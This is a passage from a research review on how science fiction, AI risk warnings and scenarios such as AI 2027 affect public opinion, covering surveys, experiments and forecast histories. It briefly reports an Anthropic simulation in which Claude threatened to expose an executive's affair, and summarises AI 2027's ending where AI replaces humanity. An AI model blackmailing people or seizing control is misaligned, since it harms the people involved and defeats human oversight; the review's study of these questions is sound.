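A likely reason is self-selection. People who already like technology may choose to watch stories about it, including dark ones. This can completely hide a drop in support caused by the stories. Suppose a town has 300 technology enthusiasts, whose support for AI would average 3.0 if they watched no science fiction, and 700 other people, whose support would average 2.2. Suppose also that 60% of the enthusiasts and 20% of the others regularly watch science fiction, and that watching it lowers every viewer's support by 0.2 points.

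| | Regular viewers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 180 people, average 2.8 | 120 people, average 3.0 |
| Other residents | 140 people, average 2.0 | 560 people, average 2.2 |
| Both together | 320 people, average 2.45 | 680 people, average 2.34 |

In a survey of this town, regular viewers would support AI slightly more than everyone else, even though the films had made each of them less supportive. Self-selection could also explain why avid viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons, if people who worry about military technology seek out films about it.

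Researchers try to correct for such differences by comparing people who are alike in other ways. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for how much people relied on technology and how far they deferred to scientists, among other things, but no questionnaire covers everything that attracts someone to both science fiction and AI. They also adjusted for each person's earlier attitude, which removes many lasting differences between fans and others but also removes the effect of past films. Someone who has feared AI since seeing *The Terminator* in 1984 would have feared it equally in March and in September 2020, so comparing the two months would show no effect. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the slow influence that cultivation theory describes.

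Another possible explanation is that fans also remember science fiction's helpful AIs, such as the android Data in *Star Trek* and Jarvis in the Marvel films. A frightening story can also make a technology exciting. David Kirby, who studies science in film, argues that films act as prototypes, showing large audiences an invention as if it already worked. *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film, generated enthusiasm for virtual reality. To separate these explanations from self-selection, researchers would have to randomly assign some people who don't normally watch science fiction to watch it for months.

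### Asking people what influenced them

In the winter of 2022–23, Bode, Huelss and colleagues surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States, and asked whether portrayals of AI weapons in popular culture had influenced their thinking about regulating such weapons (*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, 2024). In India 57% said yes, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France, while 51% of the Japanese respondents were unsure.

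These figures may overstate how much films matter. When the next question asked respondents to explain the influence of films, between 42% (United States) and 76% (Japan) answered that they didn't know. Earlier questions had also described four common stories about AI in war, including a machine uprising, so everyone already had such stories in mind. Bode and colleagues conclude that they can't firmly judge how far popular culture affects attitudes to regulation.

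The differences between countries don't fit the idea that familiar stories produce fear. Indian respondents were among the most familiar with the four stories, and only 9% said none had influenced them, yet their written comments on AI were the most positive. In Japan, 34% said none had influenced them, and the uprising story had little influence, but most comments on AI weapons were still negative. This is weak evidence because the countries differ in many other ways. For instance, some Japanese respondents objected to war of any kind.

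### The imagination gap

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) examined what people can imagine, whereas the surveys above measured support and opposition. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, 30 between October 2021 and April 2022 and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very negative and a very positive future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

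The students described dark futures easily, often by referring to films. About a third used a title as shorthand, and one answered only "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were shorter and vaguer. They hoped for better healthcare, or for robots that would cook and clean, and these futures often differed little from the present. Across all the interviews, students mentioned only a few positive examples from science fiction, such as *Star Wars* and *Her*. Vicsek and Pinter use the term "AI futures imagination gap" to mean that people can picture and describe bad futures with AI much more readily than good ones. They attribute the gap to the wide circulation of dark stories.

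References to films were common even among students who didn't watch them. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without being asked. Of the eight students who said it hadn't influenced them, seven still mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Plots now reach people through jokes, memes and conversation, so a survey that counts only hours of viewing will miss part of the films' influence.

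Most of the students thought the films exaggerated real problems, and they placed the darkest outcomes 100 to 200 years away, if they expected them at all. They considered modest improvements, such as robots that help around the house, more achievable. The futures that came to mind most easily did not seem the most likely, contrary to what Tversky and Kahneman's idea of availability would suggest. Perhaps the plots were so famous that students knew to discount them. A less familiar story, like the dark sketch of Harbour, might not put readers on their guard. A few students had even become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative.

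The interviews are stronger evidence of the gap than of its cause. Vicsek and Pinter did not ask about other subjects, so students might have had the same difficulty with a good future for cities or schools. Trouble makes a better story than contentment in any genre, as Orwell complained and one student said of drama. To show that science fiction causes the gap, researchers would need to find a smaller gap among people who had encountered fewer dark stories, or narrow it by giving people detailed hopeful ones.

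The gap matters for choosing goals, whatever its cause. Someone who can describe several ways for a town to lose control of its clinics, but can describe better healthcare only vaguely, knows what to prevent but has little idea what to aim for. Vicsek and Pinter argue that this could limit public debate to avoiding harm, though they did not test whether it does.

The second round of interviews is also the most recent evidence here on how fiction relates to views of AI. By then many students had used ChatGPT or similar tools. They relied less on films and more on their own experience, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. For some, though, AI that could hold a fluent conversation made the old plots seem less far-fetched. The sample is a small group of educated young people in one city, so it can't show how attitudes have changed elsewhere. But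 the interviews are a good reason not to assume that the American results from 2020 still hold.

### Do people fear AI because of films?

The evidence doesn't show that dark fiction generally turns viewers against AI. In the American experiments, neither reminders of science fiction nor pictures of menacing film AIs changed average opinion. Frequent viewers were not generally more hostile to AI. When Brewer and colleagues asked people in 2020 for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 13% mentioned a danger and 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 1% mentioned both. Many answers were a single word or short phrase, so some people who wrote only "Terminator" may have been expressing a fear. Even so, most people who mentioned a danger did not refer to fiction, and their concerns included surveillance and lost jobs.

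Films could still have had a slow influence that these methods would miss. If almost everyone has absorbed the story of a machine uprising, comparing viewers with non-viewers will show no difference, because the story has affected both groups. None of these researchers randomly assigned people to watch a full-length film about dangerous AI and then measured their fear of real AI weeks later. Such an experiment would show the effect of one film, but not the cumulative effect of watching many over a lifetime.

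The claim also has a political use. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a review in Hungarian, describes research by Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers and studied documents and media coverage. She argued that scientists used science fiction as an alibi. They blamed films for the public's worries about a technology, which let them dismiss those worries without debating them. Reasonable concerns about AI are easy to dismiss this way because they can sound like film plots. A resident who asks whether the council could still overrule Harbour may remind an official of Skynet, but that resemblance isn't evidence either way.

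## Experiments with warnings about AI and personal stories of policy futures

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Since then, people have seen dark AI futures in the news as well as in films. Some critics argue that these warnings distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their predictions before collecting the data.

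Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about catastrophe from AI, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing would be consistent across topics.

People who saw the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. Their concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, catastrophe headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fits the critics' argument, but the drop narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment,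 the difference was small and in the other direction, so the drop was probably due to chance.

These ratings can't fully settle the dispute, because a person can rate both kinds of danger highly without choosing between them, whereas a legislature has limited time and a newspaper has limited space. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said only that talk of distant dangers need not make people less watchful about current ones.

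It is also unclear which judgment the headlines changed. The question about capability asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which mixes what will happen with what could happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third experiment, people thought existential risks were less likely than present harms but rated their impact about the same. People probably did not use the impact scale to compare the two, since that would mean they thought a threat to humanity's existence mattered no more than biased software. The scale is therefore a poor guide to how bad they think each future would be.

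A headline about experts who fear losing control of AI isn't an absorbing story, because it has no character like Marit to follow and no scene like the flooded road to picture. The experiments show that a few lines of warning can shift people's answers slightly, but they don't show what a reader would think after an hour with a detailed scenario.

### Longer warnings, before and after

Between January and May 2026, researchers at New York University and Boston University tested a longer text as a secondary part of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a study of whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks". Such language made little or no difference among 718 people who read neutral articles with or without it. To find out whether a single reading session could change anyone's views, the researchers gave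 another 97 people a packet they called "Doomsday".

The packet contained excerpts from three nonfiction texts: a white paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers of AI, and a report by the AI company Anthropic. The report comes close to telling a short story when it describes a simulation in which the company's model Claude threatened to tell an executive's wife and superiors about his affair.

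After reading the packet, people judged AI's effect on society less favourably. Their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if views had shifted than if they hadn't, which is extremely strong evidence of a shift but doesn't show how large it was. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, but the researchers asked different questions before and after, which may account for some of the change.

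The same problem seems to have hidden an effect of the Doomsday packet on fear of losing control of AI. Average agreement with statements about losing control fell from 3.21 to 3.07 after people read the packet, a result the researchers treat as inconclusive. But the later statements were harder to accept, including one that said humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI systems. Agreement fell much further, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points, among people who read the neutral articles. Because the researchers assigned the packets at random, comparing the groups is a better test than comparing answers before and after reading, and it suggests that the Doomsday packet made people more worried about control.

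Readers' preferences changed less. Six questions covered the replacement of human work, including whether people would still want a human doctor and human teachers in 10 to 20 years. Taken together, the answers suggested no change in these preferences. Readers could therefore come to see AI more negatively without changing their minds about where they would accept it.

The Harvard book talk had no comparison group. The speaker, Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event tested argument more than storytelling, with a 13-minute talk, about 35 minutes of conversation with Kestin and 13 minutes of audience questions.

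Kestin and Soares also asked people how much they had heard about the subject before the event. Among the 15 who had heard a little, the average estimate of the risk rose by 12 percentage points and nobody's fell. The average rose by 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, eight didn't change their estimates and two lowered them. Those who had heard only a little may have raised their estimates most because they had the most to learn or because they knew the fewest objections, but the survey results don't show which. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when the discussion could have changed how much people remembered knowing.

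For the risk question, attendees were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. An attendee could therefore raise her answer from 50% to 70% and still expect governments to step in and prevent the disaster.

### Warnings as a reason to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would mobilise the public to demand rules for AI. The four researchers, from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, openly argue for building this public pressure. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three each on children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

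Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person chose the most and least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, and worst or second-worst in most demographic groups.

This method ranks messages but doesn't measure how well any of them works. Suppose everyone would sign a petition about extinction but finds losing their job a slightly better reason to sign. The extinction message would lose every comparison with the jobs message, even though either message would get everyone to sign. The researchers did not measure whether anyone signed anything or changed their mind. Their result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a warning can convince people that AI could cause a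 catastrophe without giving them their strongest reason to act.

Vivid wording did not always work. One mental health message used what the researchers call a storytelling approach, with a speaker recalling that an AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The message did so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme. A single sentence may be too short to absorb anyone, but it can still sound contrived.

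Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They also argue that the scenario *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to the public because people underestimate exponential growth. They base both explanations on research about other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for either in the case of AI.

Putting a near date on a danger doesn't seem to make readers feel that it will happen to them. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which people read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the 2026 date were not significantly more worried than those given the later dates.

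### Writing a story about one's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives under a possible policy future. They wanted to increase psychological closeness, which is how near an event feels to oneself. Closeness differs from absorption. Readers can be absorbed in Marit's troubles and still feel that those troubles have nothing to do with them, and they can find a report on hospital closures dull but feel that it concerns them directly.

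A participant first answers the system's questions about her circumstances and routines. One AI program uses her answers to write an opening in which the event begins during her ordinary day. A second predicts how the event would affect her, and a third combines the opening and the effects into a plot. She then continues the story herself. When she pauses, a fourth program offers a few words, which she can accept or ignore. If applied to the dark sketch, the system might replace Marit's town with the participant's own, and the flooded road with the one she drives to work.

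In the first experiment (April 2026), participants wrote for six minutes about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. In the second (August), they wrote for seven minutes about a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a ready-made story, and the other used the same system to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours.

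The table shows how many standard deviations (SD) higher people who wrote the personal story scored than each comparison group. Positive figures for policy attitudes mean more support for science funding or for protecting satellites. The last two rows divide people by how familiar they said they were with the issue beforehand.

| Outcome | Science funding, against ready-made story | Science funding, against unrelated writing | Satellites, against ready-made story | Satellites, against unrelated writing |
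|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Policy attitudes, less familiar people | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Policy attitudes, more familiar people | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Felt closeness rose by nearly the same amount in both experiments, which had 1,007 and 894 participants, but attitudes did not. For science funding, the effect compared with unrelated writing (about celebrities and colours) could be due to chance. The effect compared with the ready-made story, 0.16 SD, is hard to interpret because the two stories had different content. The ready-made story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, so it showed what science achieves and not what happens when funding falls. Its readers also ended up slightly less supportive than the people who did the unrelated writing, so the gap comes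 partly from a weak comparison story.

The satellite experiment is a fairer test because its ready-made story, a scenario from a NATO workshop, covered the same subject that participants wrote about, the everyday consequences of a satellite attack. Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would vote against a candidate who cut funding for satellite security. People who had written their own story averaged 72, readers of the NATO scenario averaged 62, and people who had written about something unrelated averaged 58.

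These questions are closer to judgments about what to aim for than almost anything in the pooled experiments. Only four of those studies measured priorities, and they found no clear effect. In the satellite experiment, a few minutes of writing raised support for spending by about half a standard deviation more than reading the scenario did. Reading the scenario, which is the kind of text government planners produce, changed overall policy attitudes by only about 0.12 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing, a difference that could be due to chance.

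People less familiar with an issue changed their attitudes more. In the science experiment, the whole effect came from the 488 people who had rated their familiarity at 1 or 2 on a seven-point scale. In the satellite experiment, both groups changed, and only the comparison with unrelated writing gives clear evidence that the less familiar group changed more. The Harvard talk showed a similar pattern.

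Ashkinaze and colleagues think the two experiments had different results because people already had settled views on science funding. Over two years, US national news outlets mentioned science funding about 30 times as often as satellite security, and political ideology accounted for more of the variation in people's views on it. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers also changed the questions, the AI model and the writing time between the experiments. If it is right, a personal story would have less effect on people's general opinion of AI, which they hear about every week, than on their answer to a narrower question they have never considered, such as whether a council should be able to overrule a clinic's software.

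### What the participants learned, and what they assumed

Some of the change looks like learning. When asked what had worked, about a third of the satellite writers who gave a substantive answer said they had discovered how much of their daily life depended on satellites, often because they pay by card or phone. That dependence affects how much an attack would harm them, so knowing about it improves their judgment of value, just as the dark sketch might alert a reader to the importance of being able to check a machine.

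Their stories did not include information about likelihood. The researchers decided in advance that the attack would happen, and they do not report asking participants in either experiment how likely they thought it was. Someone who became more eager to spend money on satellite security may have come to see an attack as worse, as more likely, or as something that could happen to her. The stories also didn't need to show that the spending would work. Among participants who criticised the satellite exercise, about one in six said that it portrayed the disruption without explaining how the attack had caused it or how policy could prevent it. Some of the science writers said they had become so occupied with their own medical problem that they lost sight of funding as a public question. A person who wants to spend more after such a story may be right, but she has not considered whether the spending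 would work.

Some people also found the concrete details hard to believe. The 14-month wait helped some participants picture the effect of the cuts, but others thought it absurd. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, with one person calling the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Average attitudes still moved more in that experiment, but only 29 people made this complaint, and their attitudes may not be the ones that moved.

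The designers kept the system from stating any policy argument, partly to reduce counterarguing. Participants write the events and draw the conclusion themselves, so there is no speaker to argue with. The researchers did not report a measure of objections, so it is unknown whether this worked. They also acknowledge that others could use the system to make invented dangers feel personal. They see some protection in people writing their own stories and being able to refuse the AI's suggestions. Participants refused most suggestions, accepting 4,068 of 23,496. But the amount of AI text people accepted was unrelated to how much closer the issue felt or what they thought of the policy, and distrust of AI didn't reduce the effect. Refusing suggestions may therefore offer little protection when someone else has chosen the event.

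### Closeness or absorption?

The researchers also measured how absorbed people had been in the stories, using four statements adapted from a short version of Green and Brock's scale. They then pooled the two experiments and compared personal stories with ready-made ones to estimate how much of the difference in attitudes was associated with felt closeness and how much with absorption. Closeness alone accounted for 0.15 SD, and closeness that led to greater absorption accounted for another 0.05 SD. Absorption that did not come from closeness accounted for none of the difference. Absorption also played a weak role in the pooled experiments on stories and plain messages.

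Three features of the study call for caution. Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned people to tasks, not to levels of closeness. They measured closeness, absorption and attitudes together at the end, and their calculation assumes that closeness produces absorption. If absorption in the story instead made the issue feel close, some of the effect attributed to closeness is due to absorption.

The measures also overlap. One statement used to measure absorption was "I could picture myself in the scene of the events described in the narrative", which is nearly a statement about closeness. In the satellite experiment, one closeness question was whether satellite security felt relevant to the person's life, and one attitude question was how important it was to them personally. Answers to such similar questions will correlate whether or not closeness causes support.

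The ready-made stories offer another way to check whether felt closeness increases support. Reading the NATO scenario raised felt closeness by 0.52 standard deviations (SD) compared with unrelated writing. Across all participants in that experiment, those who felt 1 SD closer were 0.62 SD more supportive of the policy. If closeness caused all of that support, the scenario should have raised attitudes by about 0.52 × 0.62 = 0.32 SD, but the actual difference was 0.12 SD. In the science experiment, the same calculation predicts a rise of 0.18 SD from the story about the girl with cancer, but attitudes fell by 0.06 SD. Either felt closeness matters less than the correlation suggests, or something else in the ready-made stories reduced support.

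In both experiments, the researchers measured attitudes straight after the writing, so the effects may have faded within days. They tested the system only as a whole, so they can't say whether the personal details, the opening or the act of writing caused most of the effect. Both futures were bad, and neither was about AI.

### The missing experiment

No known randomised experiment has asked people which futures they want after they read a full story about an AI future, such as *AI 2027*, or watched a film about one. The closest studies used headlines and articles warning about AI, or personal stories about other subjects. Research on entertainment fiction used pictures, reminders and a film about a friendly household robot.

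A survey experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) changed one feature of an imagined AI future and measured support for it. Respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Some read that the project had no safeguards, while a control group read nothing about safeguards. Among AI researchers, 54% of the control group supported the project, compared with 22% of those who read that it had no safeguards. The difference is large, but the scenario was a bare premise with no plot, and lower support is a reasonable response to learning that a project has no safeguards. The experiment doesn't show whether a more dramatic version would change support if the safeguards stayed the same.

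A test of a full scenario would need at least three groups. One would read the story, another a plain report with the same content, and the third something unrelated. Some story readers should get a different ending, with the same facts about the technology and its controls, to show whether the ending alone changes their answers. Everyone would answer separate questions about how likely the future is, how good it would be, and what their government should do about it, including what it should give up to do it. They would answer again some weeks later, after reading the best objections to the story. Half the stories should describe futures that go well, since nearly all the experiments with warnings and personal stories used futures that go badly.

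Such an experiment would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a story's effect against unrelated material, if stories about AI have the average effect of 0.24 SD that Rahmani and colleagues found. It would need about 800 in each group to have the same chance of detecting an advantage of 0.14 SD over a plain report, which is Oschatz and Marker's pooled estimate. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that for each of their three experiments, so the cost of recruiting participants doesn't explain why nobody seems to have run the test.

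## AI scenarios and films that reached mass audiences

Without such an experiment, the closest evidence on full-length stories about the future comes from works that large audiences chose to read or watch. Researchers surveyed the public around the release of two older films, and the results help us judge what effects recent AI stories may have had.

### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of its reception. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over. Conservatives feared it would, and the publisher of *National Review* predicted "an ignorant public hysteria". A doctors' group cleared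 its members' schedules for the next day to help distressed viewers, but the hotlines stayed largely quiet.

*The Day After* hardly changed opinion on nuclear policy. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys before and after the broadcast on the same evening and found no transformation of views on armaments or nuclear war. The one surprise was a gain for President Reagan, whose policies many people had expected the film to damage. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed dozens of studies of the film, some of which questioned people within minutes and others after months, and these studies repeatedly found no effect on policy preferences. Support for a mutual nuclear freeze had little room to grow, since 77% of Americans already favored one. The film also showed what a nuclear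 war would do without addressing how to prevent one.

After the broadcast, people did become more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own chances of survival, and for a few weeks they thought about nuclear war more often. The film seems to have made nuclear war look worse without changing what people wanted their government to do about it.

Studies disagree about whether *The Day After* changed how likely people thought a nuclear war was. Fiske reports no effect. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and found that their estimates had changed. Overpeck cites a poll, reported in *Time*, in which more people thought nuclear war unlikely after watching. Availability predicts the opposite, because a vivid picture of nuclear war should make it seem more likely.

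Schofield and Pavelchak also found that many of the changes occurred across their whole sample, including people who had not watched. The film had been on magazine covers and in the news for weeks, so non-viewers had encountered much of the same material. Suppose that the share of people who often think about nuclear war rises from 30% to 42% among viewers and from 30% to 40% among non-viewers. A before-and-after study of viewers would put the film's effect at 12 percentage points, while a comparison with non-viewers would put it at two. The first figure includes the effects of everything else that happened in those weeks, and the second leaves out any effect the publicity had on both groups.

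After the broadcast, people in this study felt less able to help prevent a war, but they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched it. Most of the action that followed was modest. According to Fiske, people who contacted antinuclear groups mainly wanted information, and Congress and the White House did not receive large numbers of letters and calls.

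Viewers who agreed about the film's message could still draw opposite conclusions from it. Overpeck describes a news programme's interviews with two politically active families, who both thought the film argued against nuclear deterrence. One called it propaganda to make Americans disarm, and the other hoped it would shake people out of complacency. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film left him "greatly depressed", but he took it as a reason to speed up research on missile defence, which the freeze campaigners would not have welcomed, and he went on deploying missiles in Europe. A survey of average opinion could not have detected an effect on one powerful viewer.

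### A climate disaster in three countries

*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 Hollywood film, shows climate change bringing on a new ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz found that Americans who had seen the film were more worried about global warming, and more inclined to act on it, than those who had not. In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema audiences before and after the film. Viewers were more concerned afterwards, but they thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely. In Germany, Fritz Reusswig and colleagues found that audiences became somewhat less sure that climate change would happen but no less willing to act.

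The British and German results are a good reason to ask about likelihood and concern separately. Viewers may have taken the impossible speed of events in the film as a sign that the whole danger was exaggerated, even as they became more concerned about the subject.

The difference between the countries may reflect the studies' methods more than national character. Leiserowitz's comparison is open to self-selection, because people who already worried about the climate may have been keener to see the film. The European studies questioned people who had already bought a ticket, so self-selection can't explain why their answers changed, but people who have just left a disaster film are unlikely to be in a settled frame of mind. Researchers would have had to use the same design in each country to compare them properly.

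### AI 2027

The best-known recent scenario about AI, *AI 2027*, appeared on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025, often month by month, as it builds a series of AI systems that do a growing share of the company's research. A Chinese rival steals one of them. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which the AI replaces humanity, and a "slowdown" ending, which is more hopeful but not obviously a future that most people would choose. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that if the AI does what its makers intend, power passes by default to a few dozen technology magnates and government officials.

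Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, by its authors' count. A video version later drew millions of views, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a story because they found claims about the future "frustratingly vague" and wanted to make predictions concrete enough for others to check later. Working through a sequence of events also made them notice questions and connections they had missed. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people. They say that their goal is predictive accuracy and that the scenario is not a recommendation. But they also wanted people to read it, so Alexander, whom the website credits with "the fun parts of the story", rewrote the team's material in an engaging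 style.

Detail has a drawback, which the *AI 2027* team acknowledges. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explains that the team tried to choose the most likely course for the large developments, then had to fill in specifics they knew were individually unlikely. They gave the goals that the AI develops in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. A reader absorbed in the plot cannot tell which sentences the team considered likely and which are there because a story needs them.

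### A fixed date and moving forecasts

The year in the title caused the most confusion. It was the year the authors thought most likely (the mode), and most of them put the median, by which they saw a 50% chance, later. Suppose a forecaster gives artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work, these chances of arriving:

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of having arrived by its end |
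|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| Later or never | 48% | |

The forecaster considers 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but gives a median of 2029 and a 74% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2027. In a post, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" version of events and said the team kept 2027 partly because changing the date would have been annoying.

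The authors' research group later published a history of their forecasts, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It gives these medians for AGI:

| When they made the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
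| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat, one under a headline about an expert delaying AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The group objected that several articles had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. The forecasts did move later, by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland, if a forecast that gives only a year is taken to mean the middle of that year.

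The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November 2026 that, assuming no deliberate slowdown, they all expected an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

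The story stayed the same while the forecasts changed. Someone who read it in April 2025 and remembered the date as 2027 would have been earlier than Kokotajlo's median that month, much earlier than his median by January 2026, and roughly in line with it by November. That agreement wouldn't mean the reader had weighed any of the evidence that moved the forecasts.

### Objections and replies

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, argues that the scenario uses storytelling where it should use forecasting. He admires the thriller-like writing but thinks it hides the lack of a mechanism. Each AI system is more impressive than the last, but the reader learns little about how anyone built it. At some of the hardest points, he notes, the text switches from engineering to politics, and readers learn what a new system can do from a briefing to the president.

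Marcus also puts the chance of the dark ending at about four in 100 billion, by giving each of eight steps in the plot a 5% chance and assuming the steps are independent. But the steps are linked, and the calculation covers only one route, so it can't support his conclusion that the chance of humanity being replaced within a decade is indistinguishable from zero. The authors had already accepted that their exact story was unlikely.

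The numerical model behind the story had problems of its own. It relied on the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete. In one of its curves, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 4.5 months. The doubling times then add up to

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months,

so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years, wherever it starts. The model stopped using the curve before that point, but its shape still made the forecast insensitive to how capable AI was at the outset. If AI needed 14 doublings to automate coding and not 10, a steady doubling time would delay the result by 18 months, and this curve would delay it by about five.

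After outside criticism, the authors corrected parts of the model and admitted that a graph they had shared did not show the model's typical output. In July 2025, Lifland pushed his median forecast back by two years, partly because of such corrections. The authors still argued that progress could accelerate in this way. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that predicting from task length has "huge weaknesses", even in the model that replaced the original, because people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. Few readers of the story would have checked any of this. The graphs and supplements may have made the story more convincing just by being there, though nobody has tested that.

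Supporters see uses for *AI 2027* that don't depend on how likely it is. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio recommended it because such work can help people notice important questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends treating AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat a crisis over Taiwan, as something to prepare for even if it is improbable. It adds that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may reasonably choose different policies, because they want different things or tolerate different risks. On this view, *AI 2027* can help a government find gaps in its plans, but the government must still decide what goals those plans should serve.

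Marcus also thinks stories of imminent superintelligence serve as marketing for AI companies and feed the fears of hawks in Washington and Beijing. He worries that they may therefore speed up the race the authors want to slow. The authors hope the scenario will start a conversation about how to reach better futures. Both sides could be right, but neither has measured how the scenario affects its readers.

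### The story and the events

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, while most descriptive claims were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. The best score on a standard coding test by mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph AI Futures Project had shared, which contained an error.

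By August 2026 the authors put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. In November they wrote that AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. They based this on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The five-month figure is uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Still, even in the authors' most aggressive August forecast, so large a speed-up had less than a 4% chance.

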